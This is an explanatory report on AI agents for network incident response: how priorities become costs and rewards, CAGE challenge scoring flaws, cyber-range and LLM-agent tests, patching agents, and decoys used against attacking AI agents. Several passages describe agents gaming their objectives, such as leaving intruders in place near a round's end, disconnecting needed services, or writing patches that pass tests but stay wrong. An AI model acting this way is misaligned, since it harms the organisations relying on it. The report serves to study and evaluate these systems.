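- An observation, *o*, is what the agent does see, such as an alert or a log entry.
- An action, *a*, is something the agent may do, including waiting.
- The transition probability, P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), is the chance that the network moves from state *s* to state *s′* after action *a*. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action.
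- The cost, *c*(*s*, *a*), is the loss from taking action *a* in state *s*. The organisation's priorities belong here.

Since the state is hidden, the agent keeps a belief, *b*(*s*), which is the probability it gives to each possible state. After each action and observation it updates the belief:

*b′*(*s′*) ∝ P(*o* | *s′*, *a*) × Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

The sum over all the earlier states *s* gives the chance of arriving in each new state. The agent multiplies this by the chance that the new state would produce the observation, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the retailer's agent puts the chance of an intruder on the order server at 10%. An alert then fires that would appear in 80% of cases with an intruder and 5% of cases without one. The agent's estimate rises to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. If the alert fired in 20% of cases without an intruder, the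 estimate would rise only to about 31%.

The agent's task is to choose actions, on the basis of everything it has seen so far, that make the expected total loss as small as possible:

minimise E[*c*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + *c*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + *c*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …]

The sum covers the future as well as the present, which is why watching can be expensive even though it costs nothing today.

*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) applies this framework to a language-model agent. The state consists of the answers to six yes-or-no questions: whether someone has contained the attack, assessed its extent, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker, strengthened the system and restored the service. Each action takes a certain number of minutes, and the agent tries to turn all six answers to yes in the shortest total time.

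Speed is a sensible goal after an attack, but this goal doesn't account for the value of each asset. Half an hour spent on the order server counts the same as half an hour spent on a spare laptop. The prompt includes an instruction to minimise unnecessary disruption, but the total that the agent minimises doesn't include disruption. In the tests, every action counted as one unit of time, plus an extra unit if a separate model judged it superfluous. Gao and colleagues list more realistic action times as future work.

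### A worked example: the order server

The figures in this example are invented. An agent finds signs of an intruder on the retailer's order server, and a breach would cost $5m. It has three options. Isolating the server means 4 hours' outage and leaves a 2% chance of a breach. Revoking the credential the intruder seems to be using means 1 hour's outage and leaves a 10% chance. Watching causes no outage and leaves a 40% chance. The expected loss of each option is

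hours of outage × cost per hour + chance of a breach × $5m.

| Action | Expected loss at $30,000 an hour | Expected loss at $200,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the server | $120,000 + $100,000 = $220,000 | $800,000 + $100,000 = $900,000 |
| Revoke the credential | $30,000 + $500,000 = $530,000 | $200,000 + $500,000 = $700,000 |
| Watch | $0 + $2,000,000 = $2,000,000 | $0 + $2,000,000 = $2,000,000 |

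The agent should isolate the server if downtime costs the retailer $30,000 an hour, but revoke the credential if it costs $200,000 an hour, as it might during a sale. The intruder and the evidence are the same in both cases.

The retailer doesn't need precise values to choose correctly. Isolating and revoking cost the same at about $133,000 an hour, so it only needs to know whether its own hourly figure is above or below that. Similarly, at $30,000 an hour, isolation is the better choice as long as a breach would cost more than $1.125m. A manager who can't say whether a breach would cost $3m or $8m has therefore given enough information to choose isolation on an ordinary day. During the sale that uncertainty matters, because isolation is better only if a breach would cost more than $7.5m.

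The calculation is also neutral about risk, since it treats a 2% chance of losing $5m as equal to a certain loss of $100,000. A company that would be bankrupted by a $5m loss should not treat them as equal. One alternative is to compare the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, a measure that *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) uses to assess how risky trained defenders are. At $200,000 an hour, the worst 5% of cases after revoking the credential all involve a breach and cost $5.2m each. After isolating the server, only two-fifths of the worst 5% involve a breach, and the average loss is $2.8m. A cautious board would therefore isolate the server even during the sale, although this costs $200,000 more on average. An agent can't infer that preference from the value of the assets, so the board has to state it.

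The weakest inputs are the probabilities. An accountant can estimate the cost of an outage, but nobody has data on how often intruders succeed after a company revokes one credential. The agent has to estimate this from its belief about the network, which may be poor where false positives arise. Gao and colleagues found that their model was worse at predicting the alerts that accompany normal activity than those from common kinds of attack, because false alarms follow no pattern.

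### How the CAGE challenges encode a ranking

The most developed public attempts to write defensive priorities as numbers come from the CAGE challenges, a series of competitions in which software agents defend a simulated network. The organiser is a working group of TTCP, a defence-research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Many entrants train their agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The rewards in the challenges are all penalties, so the best possible score is zero.

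*Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the penalties in CAGE 2, from 2022. The defender loses 0.1 points per turn for each ordinary machine on which the attacker has administrator access, and 1 point for each server. It also loses 10 points when the attacker disrupts the operational server, and 1 point whenever it restores a machine. The penalty for restoring a machine represents the disruption to users, according to *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025).

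These four numbers make a server count as much as ten ordinary machines and determine when a repair is worthwhile. If the attacker never moved on from an ordinary machine, restoring it would take ten turns to break even, compared with one turn for a server. The competition's rounds last 30, 50 or 100 turns, so a defender near the end of a round can score better by leaving an intruder on an ordinary machine. No real organisation would want that, because its network doesn't stop running after a fixed number of turns.

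TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* has a more realistic set of priorities. Its network supports drone patrols from a military base, and the agents must keep operations running as the importance of each zone changes with the mission. The table gives the points the defender loses when the attacker disrupts a service or when a user reaches a compromised service.

| Zone | Before the missions | During mission A | During mission B |
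|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Contractor network | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted zone A | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Operational zone A | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Restricted zone B | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Operational zone B | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Operational zone A is among the least important places before the missions begin and the most important during mission A. During that mission, the defender loses 10 points whenever a user's local work fails there, whether the attacker or the defender caused the failure. Restoring a machine takes five turns, during which its user can't work, so a defender that restores machines freely can do as much damage by this measure as the attacker.

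### How the translation goes wrong

A priority that nobody states has, in effect, a weight of zero. CAGE 4 has no penalty for destroying evidence, so a defender trained on it has no reason to preserve any before wiping a machine. The organisation may later need that evidence to show a regulator which records the intruder copied. People notice such gaps more easily. For example, an analyst about to erase a server may remember the regulator even if the procedure doesn't mention it. A language model may also preserve the evidence, because it was trained on a lot of text about incident response, but the organisation can't rely on it to do so.

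Conflicts between confidentiality and availability are harder to remove, because both priorities are legitimate and a single action can serve one while harming the other. The order server example shows how an agent can settle such a conflict once someone has assigned a value to each side. Without those values, the outcome depends on which priority the agent's training or prompt happens to emphasise.

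Priorities can also change during an incident. In CAGE 4 they change in a known sequence, and the simulator automatically sends the agents an update on which zones should be able to communicate in the new phase. A company has to arrange such updates itself. If the retailer's sale starts at 6 a.m. and nobody has updated the cost of an outage, the agent will isolate the order server when it should revoke the credential, at an extra expected cost of $200,000. Slow actions make the problem worse. An agent in CAGE 4 can't cancel a restoration, so starting one just before the mission will keep the machine out of use when it is most needed.

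An agent can still satisfy the measure and miss its purpose. *CybORG++* (2024) fixes errors that could lead to this in the simulator behind CAGE 2. In the original, only certain types of exploit reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised machine. An agent trained on it would have had less reason to resist other types, however serious.

In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) found a similar flaw in the newer challenge. The simulator deducts one point each time a defender orders a restoration, a penalty missing from the published tables. For KEEP, one of the two defenders that researchers usually compare against, this penalty made up 41.4% of the points lost. The code describes it as a penalty for the machine's downtime, but the published tables already penalise downtime through users' failed work, so a defender can lose points twice for the same interruption.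 The penalty is also the same for an idle office computer as for a machine in the middle of a mission.

If an agent is still busy with an earlier action, the simulator silently discards the new order but still deducts the point for it. Rice and colleagues tested the effect with a supervisory rule that had information on which machines the attacker held and ordered the agents to restore them. With the other reference defender, H-MARL, the rule improved the rest of the score by 21.7 points per round but added 46 points in restoration penalties. The official score was therefore 24.3 points worse, and anyone choosing a defender by it would have rejected a change that reduced the harm from the attack.

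A simple objective can work better than a detailed one. Bates and colleagues compared detailed tables of penalties with simpler rewards, partly because the tables create "potentially arbitrary numerical equivalences" between states of the network and actions. They trained each agent 25 times and tested the results over 1,000 rounds. In their simplest simulator, which had networks of 2 to 50 machines, the best average results came from agents that gained one point for each turn with no compromised machine and lost one point for each turn when the attacker held every machine. These agents lost fewer machines to the attacker than those trained on detailed penalties. The simpler rewards could also produce agents that used costly actions sparingly, without an explicit penalty for them.

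But one simple reward, a penalty only for losing every machine, produced the worst agents of all, probably because they rarely got any feedback to learn from. The rewards also treat every machine in that simulator as equally valuable, so the experiment doesn't show how to rank an order server against a laptop. It supports only the narrower conclusion that adding a penalty for every undesirable event can make a trained defender worse.

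Bates and colleagues also noticed that the usual scores count compromised machines only at the end of each turn. If an attacker takes a machine and the defender recovers it within the same turn, the score shows no loss, although a real attacker might have copied the data. They therefore counted compromised machines both during and at the end of each turn, and judged every agent on the larger count, regardless of the reward used to train it. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) describes a similar precaution, in which agents learn from an altered reward while the researchers also record the original one. An organisation could likewise judge its agent on outages and losses that the agent's own objective leaves out.

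The same problem could arise with the patching directive. Its deadlines can change, and an agency gets longer to fix a system if it takes that system off the internet. Disconnecting a system is often sensible, but an agent whose only goal was to avoid overdue fixes could achieve it by disconnecting public services that people need.

### Weights, rankings or written policy

An organisation can give its priorities to a language-model agent as numerical weights, a strict ranking, or a policy in ordinary language. Direct comparisons of how faithfully agents follow each form seem to be lacking, so most of the evidence comes from systems that use only one.

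**Numerical weights** let an agent accept a small loss in one place to avoid a large one elsewhere. The CAGE defenders show how strongly weights can shape behaviour, but those agents learned the weights in training. A language model that is given "an hour's outage costs $30,000" in its prompt has to apply the figure correctly each time. An organisation can rely less on the model by having it predict the result of each action and leaving the arithmetic to ordinary software. In a design by Gao and colleagues, the model proposes three actions and simulates the recovery after each, and an algorithm adds up the times and picks the shortest. The algorithm follows the objective exactly, so the remaining errors come from the model's predictions and the objective itself.

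**Strict rankings** are easier for a board to agree on because nobody has to put a price on anything, but they can lead to poor decisions when outcomes are uncertain. If the retailer ranks customer data strictly above uptime, its agent will isolate the order server however much each hour of downtime costs, because isolation leaves a 2% chance of a breach and revoking the credential leaves 10%. If it ranks uptime first, the agent will only watch, accepting a 40% chance of a breach. Neither ranking leads the agent to revoke the credential, which is the sensible compromise during a sale. Setting a limit on the chance of a breach fixes much of this. "Keep the chance of a breach to 10% or less, then minimise the outage" leads the agent to revoke the credential, while a 5% limit leads it to isolate the server. A limit is also a natural way for a board to express its risk appetite.

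Borrowed rankings can also conflict. The prompt that Gao and colleagues use ranks containment first and preserving evidence third. Under the guidance accompanying CISA's directive, as Inside Privacy summarises it, agencies are to preserve evidence 2 to 24 hours after CISA lists a flaw as exploited and begin containment 6 to 24 hours after the listing. They are to coordinate the two steps so that containment doesn't destroy evidence or alert the intruder too soon. The guidance is for machines that intruders may have compromised, while the prompt is for confirmed attacks. Each order may therefore be right in its own setting, but an agent given only one would apply it in both.

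**Written policy** can express exceptions that a number or a ranking cannot. The retailer could write that the agent should isolate any server with customer records if there is strong evidence of an intruder, except during a sale, when it should revoke credentials first and call the duty manager. A language model can read this policy directly, but it has to decide what counts as strong evidence. At 64% confidence, one model might act and another might wait, and both responses could be consistent with the policy. The retailer can reduce this variation by testing the policy on past incidents and rewriting the sentences that produce the wrong response.

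The evidence on whether agents follow written policy is mostly practitioners' judgement. Slankamenac told IT-Online that an agent whose prompt forbids it to disable a privileged account without approval "will probably follow it". He would enforce any rule that matters through permissions, for example by running an agent that must never delete infrastructure under an account without permission to delete it. This works for prohibitions because software can check an account's permissions, but it can't check in the same way whether isolating the order server was worth four hours without sales. That judgement still depends on the weights, the limit and the policy, and on somebody remembering to change them when the sale begins.

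## How well do agents defend when tested?

An agent can have its owner's priorities exactly right and still defend badly because it misreads the evidence or chooses an action that doesn't work. Researchers mostly test containment, investigation and repair separately, and the results vary considerably. A score means little without a comparison to what the organisation would otherwise have, whether that is a fixed playbook, experienced staff or no response. Few studies include such a baseline, and most compare agents only with each other.

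### Training a defender in a simulator

Most research on automatic containment uses reinforcement learning, in which a defender makes many mistakes as it learns. No organisation would allow that on a working network, so researchers use simulators such as CybORG, which was used in the CAGE challenges.

A training round usually starts with an attacker already controlling one machine on a simulated network. Each turn, the defender receives an observation, such as a list of machines with suspicious activity, and picks an action, such as restoring one of them. The attacker and the simulated users also act, and the simulator then determines what succeeded and deducts the penalties. At first the defender chooses almost at random. After each batch of rounds, the training algorithm compares the points that followed each action with the points it had predicted, and makes the actions that did better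 than predicted more likely in similar situations. Training, which sometimes takes millions of turns, produces a policy, which here is a neural network that takes in an observation and gives a probability for each possible action.

Agents defend well inside the simulator. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the scores of a winning entry in an early CAGE challenge, averaged over 1,000 rounds in each setting. In rounds of 100 turns, the defender lost an average of 8.09 points against an attacker that heads straight for the operational server and 4.58 against one that explores the network first. Both losses are small, since the defender loses 10 points for a single turn with that server compromised. The entry's designers conclude that the server is on average never compromised. This slightly overstates the result, because an average loss of 8.09 could include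 some rounds in which the server was compromised. When the attacker did nothing, the defender lost no points, so it left a healthy network alone.

The first two CAGE challenges used a small office network and the third used a network of drones, according to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023). CAGE 4 is larger and has several defending agents. Rice and colleagues closely reproduced the published scores of its two reference defenders, at about −191 for KEEP and −131 for H-MARL, and then changed the attacker. The standard attacker follows a script that sets the probability of each next move. Their harsher version also follows a script, which they wrote without using AI. After scanning a machine, it usually has an 80% chance of trying to exploit it, up from 50%, and it repeatedly returns to disrupt machines it already controls. The defenders' losses rose about sixfold,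 from 187 to 1,116 points for KEEP and from 136 to 843 for H-MARL.

A more destructive attacker would do more damage against any defender, so the increase doesn't prove that these two failed to adapt. But a published CAGE 4 score measures performance against one attack script, and an organisation has no reason to expect its own attackers to follow it.

The scores also depend on luck. KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, and Rice and colleagues found that two identical copies can differ by up to 14.9 points after 100 rounds on the same simulated networks. Only 4.65 points separated the top two entries on the challenge's leaderboard. The researchers also trained KEEP from scratch three times, using a corrected version of its published procedure, and the average scores ranged from −190 to −317. An organisation that trained its own copy might therefore get a much weaker defender than the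 published one. By the measure KEEP uses, only 45.6% of the published copy's restorations were justified, and the rest interrupted somebody's work unnecessarily.

### Why the results transfer poorly

Researchers call the difference between a simulator and a working network the sim-to-real gap. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) attributes the simulator's part of this gap to how it imitates machines and how it imitates people. Software can imitate machines quite faithfully by running virtual copies of them, but people are harder to imitate. Ordinary users matter as much as attackers, because an agent trained without simulated users may learn to stop attacks by blocking traffic the business needs.

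*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from the US Army Cyber Institute, identifies two further problems. Simulators often give the defender a complete, clear view of the network, while real defenders get partial, late and noisy information. Most policies also have a fixed number of inputs and outputs. If the online retailer from the earlier example added ten servers, a policy trained on the old network could not readily handle them, and the retailer would have to retrain it. If the retailer bought a tool that allowed a new kind of response, its engineers would have to redesign the policy as well as retrain it.

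*FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites experiments in which success rates fell as low as 66% when defenders moved from simulation to emulation, where virtual machines run real software. The paper's own defender skips the simulator and trains in an emulated network from the start. Because real software responds slowly, the defender learns a model of how the network behaves and practises mostly inside that model. The test bed, which the paper calls an "operational network", has no real attackers or users.

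Small differences between networks can make a defence fail. *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) describes an intrusion detector that found nearly all the hostile traffic on the network where it was trained. Detection collapsed after minor changes, such as a different mix of network protocols. A containment agent that relied on this detector would have had little to act on, however good its policy.

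The format of the logs can also affect how well an agent defends, even when the attack is the same. In *ARENA*, Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) recorded one five-stage ransomware attack in three common log formats and gave each version to a simple rule-based agent. The agent detected all five stages in every format. But one format records a program and its network connection in separate rows, and with that format the agent identified the responsible program for only three stages, so it could not always identify what to stop. A second agent, which matched up the rows, identified the program for all five stages, so the logs contained the necessary information. Both were small agents built for the experiment. The result shows that an agent with a perfect detection score can still fail in this way, but not how common such failures are.

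### Two hours on a cyber range

The most realistic test of learned containment so far used the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range, a network of virtual machines for security exercises. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, trained defensive agents in a simulator, then had them protect 37 machines for two hours at a time. Earlier tests outside simulators had used fewer than ten machines in a fixed layout.

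An automated tool called Lore carried out the attacks. In one setting it took the fastest route to the payroll machine, and in the other it explored more widely with more techniques. In about half the conditions, simulated employees exchanged emails and opened files, and a simulated administrator sometimes ran commands on other people's machines, as an intruder also does. The defender checked for new alerts every 30 seconds. It could wait, shut a machine down, or cut it off from the other parts of the network, but it had no command to reverse either step.

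The scoring is unusually close to what an organisation would want. An outside party, which had also devised the network's purpose, rated each class of machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. At every check, the defender lost points equal to the confidentiality and integrity ratings of each machine the attacker controlled. It also lost the full availability rating for each machine it had shut down and half that rating for each machine it had cut off.

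The researchers compared two learned defenders with a rule that acted on every alert, a defender that did nothing, and five people experienced in analysing logs. The table gives the average points lost when simulated employees were present. The figures in brackets show how many of those points were lost because of the defender's own actions.

| Defender | Attacker heading for payroll | Exploring attacker |
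|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 (0) | 10,875 (0) |
| Fixed rule | 9,525 (8,046) | 12,157 (10,107) |
| Learned, trained on perfect alerts | 13,205 (11,770) | 14,270 (12,456) |
| Learned, trained on faulty alerts | 5,812 (4,157) | 8,597 (5,565) |
| People | 2,956 (815) | 2,875 (1,069) |

Doing nothing scored better than every automated defender against the attacker heading for payroll, because the attack compromised few valuable machines and the ratings heavily penalised shutting machines down. The better of the two learned defenders prevented 1,228 points of damage but caused 4,157 points of disruption. This agent would be worth switching on only if damage counted for about 3.4 times as much. The same agent was worth using against the exploring attacker, which took over many more machines, because it prevented 7,843 points of damage and caused 5,565 points of disruption.

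False alarms account for most of the disruption. While the simulated employees were working, the monitoring software wrongly reported a given sign of attack in an average of 3.3% of checks, or about eight false reports in two hours. A learned defender trained with 1% of signs missing and 1% false waited at 94% of steps, compared with 85% for one trained in a simulator where alerts were always right. This change in training cut the defender's losses by more than half against the attacker heading for payroll.

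Against the exploring attacker, the people prevented more damage than the better learned defender and caused less than a fifth as much disruption. But only two people faced that attacker, and the three who faced the other one did about as well as no defence at all. The people also had plenty of time, since an undefended attack took about two hours to reach its goals. The test therefore doesn't measure how people would manage against an intruder who needs 15 minutes, which is when an agent's speed should help most.

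The experiment also had an encouraging result: removing up to three machines from the network made no significant difference to the defenders' scores. These defenders describe the network by types of machine and the links between them instead of a fixed list. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) describes their training, in which the researchers varied the network's size, the attacker's strategy and its starting point so that the defenders could not memorise one case. Nyberg and colleagues still consider the approach far from practical for a real organisation, mainly because it is so sensitive to false alarms.

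### A language-model agent for incident response

A language model already has some knowledge of security before anyone trains it to defend a network, and it can read logs directly. In principle, that avoids the need to build a simulator for each network. The agent that Gao and colleagues presented in February 2026 is a useful example because they describe each step. They took a fairly small open-weight model, with 14 billion parameters, and trained it further on 50,000 examples of incidents with correct answers. It then handles a new incident as follows:

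1. It reads a description of the network, the logs and the alerts, and estimates which of the six recovery goals the response has already met.
2. It guesses the attacker's tactics and predicts what kinds of alert they should produce. If too few of the predictions match the logs (the suggested threshold is 60%), it reconsiders its guess.
3. It imagines three complete recoveries for each of three possible next actions, and chooses the action with the shortest average time.
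4. It compares the alerts that follow with those it predicted. If they differ a lot, a larger model, GPT-5.2, suggests a different tactic, and the agent plans again from there.

In one incident in the test data, ransomware has infected an old Windows server, which is contacting a machine on the internet. The model response disconnects the server and blocks the outside address, then looks for other machines contacting the same address. It copies the server's disk as evidence before wiping the machine, upgrading it and restoring the data from a backup. Simulating the rest of the recovery is meant to help the agent find a sensible order like this, instead of choosing each step because it sounds plausible.

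In the first step, the model got all six goals exactly right 98% of the time on test examples of the same type as its training data. On incidents from four public collections of logs, its recovery plans were up to 23% shorter than those of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which are much larger general-purpose models. It failed to reach full recovery about as often as they did. Removing either the extra training or the simulated recoveries made the plans noticeably worse. Revising the guess about the attacker helped only a little, perhaps because most plans in the test had about five actions, which left little time for a wrong guess to matter.

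The 23% is a saving in steps and penalties, not minutes, and it excludes the time the agent takes to plan. On one high-end graphics processor, the agent took an average of 20 minutes to produce a five-action plan, which would have been too late for the 15-minute intrusion that Google described. An organisation could use a playbook for the urgent step of isolating the machine, and use the agent only for what comes afterwards.

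The incidents were also recordings, so no action could break a service or push an attacker into trying something else. GPT-5.2 both judged which actions were effective and advised the agent when it revised its guess. If GPT-5.2 is wrong about how to remove a particular kind of malware, the agent could act on that error and still be judged effective. Gao and colleagues compared their agent only with other models, so it is unknown whether the agent would beat a competent analyst or a good playbook.

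### Investigating alerts

Agents should have an easier time with investigation, because a wrong search does no harm. The first stage is triage, deciding whether to close an alert or pass it to an analyst. An agent that passes on every alert saves analysts no work, but if it closes an alert from a real attack, that alert may never be examined again.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test built by replaying four days of recorded activity, including an attack, through working security software. An agent receives one alert and has to decide what to look for in the surrounding logs. The sample contained 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack. The researchers tested five common designs for language-model agents, from a single pass with a few searches to designs that review their own conclusions. The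 best design missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%.

The agents' records show that when a search returned nothing, the agents often took this as a sign that nothing had happened, although they may have searched in the wrong place. In such cases, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts. The British Library's staff made a similar judgement before they reopened the account.

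Having agents check their own work made their decisions less accurate. One self-reviewing design corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. During review, the agents mostly reread the evidence they already had. They also made about as many searches before closing an alert as before passing it on, even though nobody checks closed alerts later.

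Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA to correct these habits. One agent plans the investigation and commits to a proposed decision, and another runs its searches. A third, working separately from the first, looks for contradictions and missing evidence. A fourth judges between them and requires stronger evidence for closing an alert than for passing it on. AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs, but only about a dozen of the alerts it sent were harmless. *CORTEX* (2025) describes an earlier system that also divides triage among specialised agents and reports large reductions in false positives, so splitting up the work looks promising.

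AIDA's score is less impressive than it looks. The researchers designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts they used to test it. The attack alerts are also very similar. Two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225, and none of the harmless alerts in the sample. A one-line filter that flagged every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false positives, slightly better than AIDA on both measures.

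The comparison shows how narrow the test is, even though nobody could have known in advance to write that filter, and failed web requests are often innocent on other networks. Nearly all the attack alerts concern an outsider scanning a website, which happens to public websites constantly, and only two concern an attacker gaining higher privileges. The test therefore can't show whether AIDA would notice the later, more dangerous part of an intrusion. The failures of the five ordinary designs are more informative, because those designs missed so many alerts that were so alike.

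A second test, in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), covers deeper investigations. It had 11 language models answer 229 questions about 25 incidents and sort 135 alerts. The tasks include examining network traffic, the contents of a computer's memory and suspicious files. The researchers work at Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency, so they had no product to sell. They took the incidents from websites that train junior analysts, because they regard a junior analyst's competence as the minimum for automation.

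Answers to many of these exercises are on the web, so a model might have memorised them. The researchers renamed the files, removed company names and rewrote the descriptions. They also changed questions that gave away part of the answer. For instance, before asking which address had scanned the network, they now ask whether there is any evidence of a scan. As a further check, they tested the models on exercises published after the models' training ended.

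The newer models in the test, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, did much better than their predecessors, especially on complex incidents, though Jajodia and colleagues still see a lot of room for improvement. Both models date from 2025, so current ones may do better still. All 25 deep investigations concern real attacks, so even a perfect score on them wouldn't show how often a model would find an attack where there was none.

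Companies' figures are harder to assess than either of these tests. Hugging Face's estimate of the time its agents saved is untested, but it does come from a real intrusion. Vendors that quote results from customers' networks usually can't release the underlying alerts, so outsiders can't count the attacks the vendors' agents missed.

### Repairing software

Repair has a clearer test than containment or investigation, because anyone can rerun the attack on the repaired program and see whether it still succeeds. According to Dotterrer and colleagues, the programs that found and patched flaws in DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge could handle only certain file formats and kinds of flaw, and their methods did not carry over to ordinary software, which is more varied.

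DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source software with planted flaws, and entrants could use language models. In the August 2025 final, the seven competing systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them, by DARPA's count. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

These results are strong, with two qualifications. The totals combine seven systems, so an organisation that ran only one would find and fix less. The $152 per task is the cost of examining one piece of software, not of producing a working patch. Even so, at that price, machines make it affordable to check software that no human expert would have had time to read.

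Developers have since moved from contests to software in use. In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced an agent called CodeMender and said it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over the previous six months. Outside projects accepted these fixes, which is better evidence than a score on the company's own test. But people reviewed every patch before submitting it, and the success rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts. OpenAI's Aardvark works similarly. According to Dotterrer and colleagues, it reads a program's code, examines each new change for flaws, confirms them in a sandbox and writes a patch.

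A patch can stop the attack, pass every test and still be wrong. Suppose the program on the retailer's order server crashes when a customer's name is longer than 64 characters, and an attacker can exploit the crash to run commands. An agent could fix this by cutting every name to 64 characters. The attack would fail and the existing tests would pass, since none of them uses a long name, but the shop would print cut-off names on parcels. Or the agent could add a length check to the web form and overlook the same flaw in the program that imports orders from a partner's site. The original attack would fail, but one through the partner's site would succeed.

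A patch can pass every test and block the known attack but still leave the program vulnerable, because the tests cover only the cases someone thought of and another attack may still work. A reviewer who knows why the program handles names the way it does may notice what the tests miss, which is one reason to keep people reviewing patches even when an agent writes all of them.

Even a correct patch may be impossible to install. The retailer may not have the source code, the software's maker may refuse to support a modified version, or the server may need a restart in the middle of a sale. If the agent sends the patch to an open-source project, volunteers have to find time to review it. Publishing a patch is also risky, because attackers can work out the flaw from the update. Google discovered a framework that does this. Faster patching therefore helps organisations that install updates promptly,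 but may expose those that don't.

### What the tests leave out

The conditions of the main containment and investigation tests are easier to judge side by side.

| Test | Attacker | Length |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE 4 | A script with set probabilities | 500 turns |
| Swedish cyber range | An automated tool with two settings | 2 hours |
| Gao and colleagues' agent | Recorded logs | Typically about 5 actions |
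| ALERT-BENCH | A recorded attack | 4 days of logs, one alert at a time |

None of these attackers adapts to the defender's patterns of behaviour to exploit them. The tool on the cyber range can try another machine when it fails on one, and the CAGE script responds to what it has already captured, but a recorded attack cannot react at all. An attacker running its own AI agent could probe the defence, see which alerts lead to a shutdown, and then trigger those alerts. On the cyber range, the automated defenders' own actions caused most of their losses, even though nobody was trying to provoke them.

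The tests also mostly leave out business consequences. The cyber range penalises outages, but the penalty for a given machine stays the same throughout the two hours, whatever work the outage interrupts. Nyberg and colleagues acknowledge that a single number may not capture what users and operators need. Gao and colleagues' score leaves out disruption. ALERT-BENCH ends when the agent closes an alert or passes it on, so the score doesn't change if an overworked analyst then ignores the alert.

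Short tests also hide problems that build up over time. At the cyber range's rate of false reports, checking every 30 seconds around the clock would produce about 95 false reports a day for each sign of attack. An agent that reacted to even a few of them would soon disconnect much of the business, or its owner would switch it off. Over several months, an organisation would also replace machines, hire staff and change its software, and each change could alter the appearance of activity that the agent had learned to recognise. The experiments on log formats and network traffic suggest that this could become a problem well within a year.

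Experience outside the laboratory would answer some of these questions, but little of it is public. Rice and colleagues know of no production network where a defender uses a response policy learned through reinforcement learning. There also appears to be no public trial in which an organisation gave an agent only its stated priorities and left it to defend a live network.

The Swedish experiment comes closest, because its priorities came from ratings by somebody other than the agents' designers. But the researchers converted those ratings into penalties themselves, trained the defenders on them in advance, and allowed only two kinds of intervention, on a network that nobody was using for real work. An agent given a board's written policy on a working network would first have to interpret it, and none of these experiments tested interpretation and defence together.

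## What can a defending agent do to an attacking one?

The defenders in these tests could restore, isolate or shut down machines, and they would have responded the same way to any intruder. A defender has other options against an attacking AI agent, because the agent chooses each step based on what the target sends back, and the defender controls the target. The defender can plant false machines for the agent to find, slow it down, move it into a copy of the system, or write text meant for the model that drives it. The company that hosts the model can also cut the agent off.

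### Decoy machines and credentials

A honeypot is a machine or service whose only purpose is to attract intruders. Defenders who use honeypots often leave fake passwords on real machines, and these passwords work only on the honeypots. An attacking agent that maps the network and tries every password it finds will probably use a fake one eventually and set off an alert.

*Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) presents a testbed for measuring how much such deception helps. The testbed runs attackers and defenders in networks of 20 to 50 virtual machines. One network copies the flaws and layout behind the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. Honeypots, fake passwords and fake data delayed a scripted copy of the Equifax attackers by 49%. They delayed a scripted attacker that already knew the network's layout by only about 2.5%, because it stole the contents of the real databases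 before it touched a decoy.

Static decoys rarely stopped the scripted attackers, which were fast enough to try every path. Defenders did better when they reacted, for example by restoring any machine that had touched a decoy. Better detection also helped. Against 10 honeypots and 50 fake passwords, one attacker still reached 86% of its goals in the Equifax network. That figure fell to 3% when the defender added software that recorded each machine's system calls, which let it detect more of the activity involving the decoys.

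Singer and colleagues also had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run the attack. It stole data in two of the ten trials without decoys and in none of the thirty with them. This is suggestive at best, because if decoys made no difference, both thefts would still have fallen among the ten trials without decoys about 6% of the time. The model also directed 88 to 92% of its commands at decoys when they were present, which is better evidence of an effect. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and attackers now have much more capable models.

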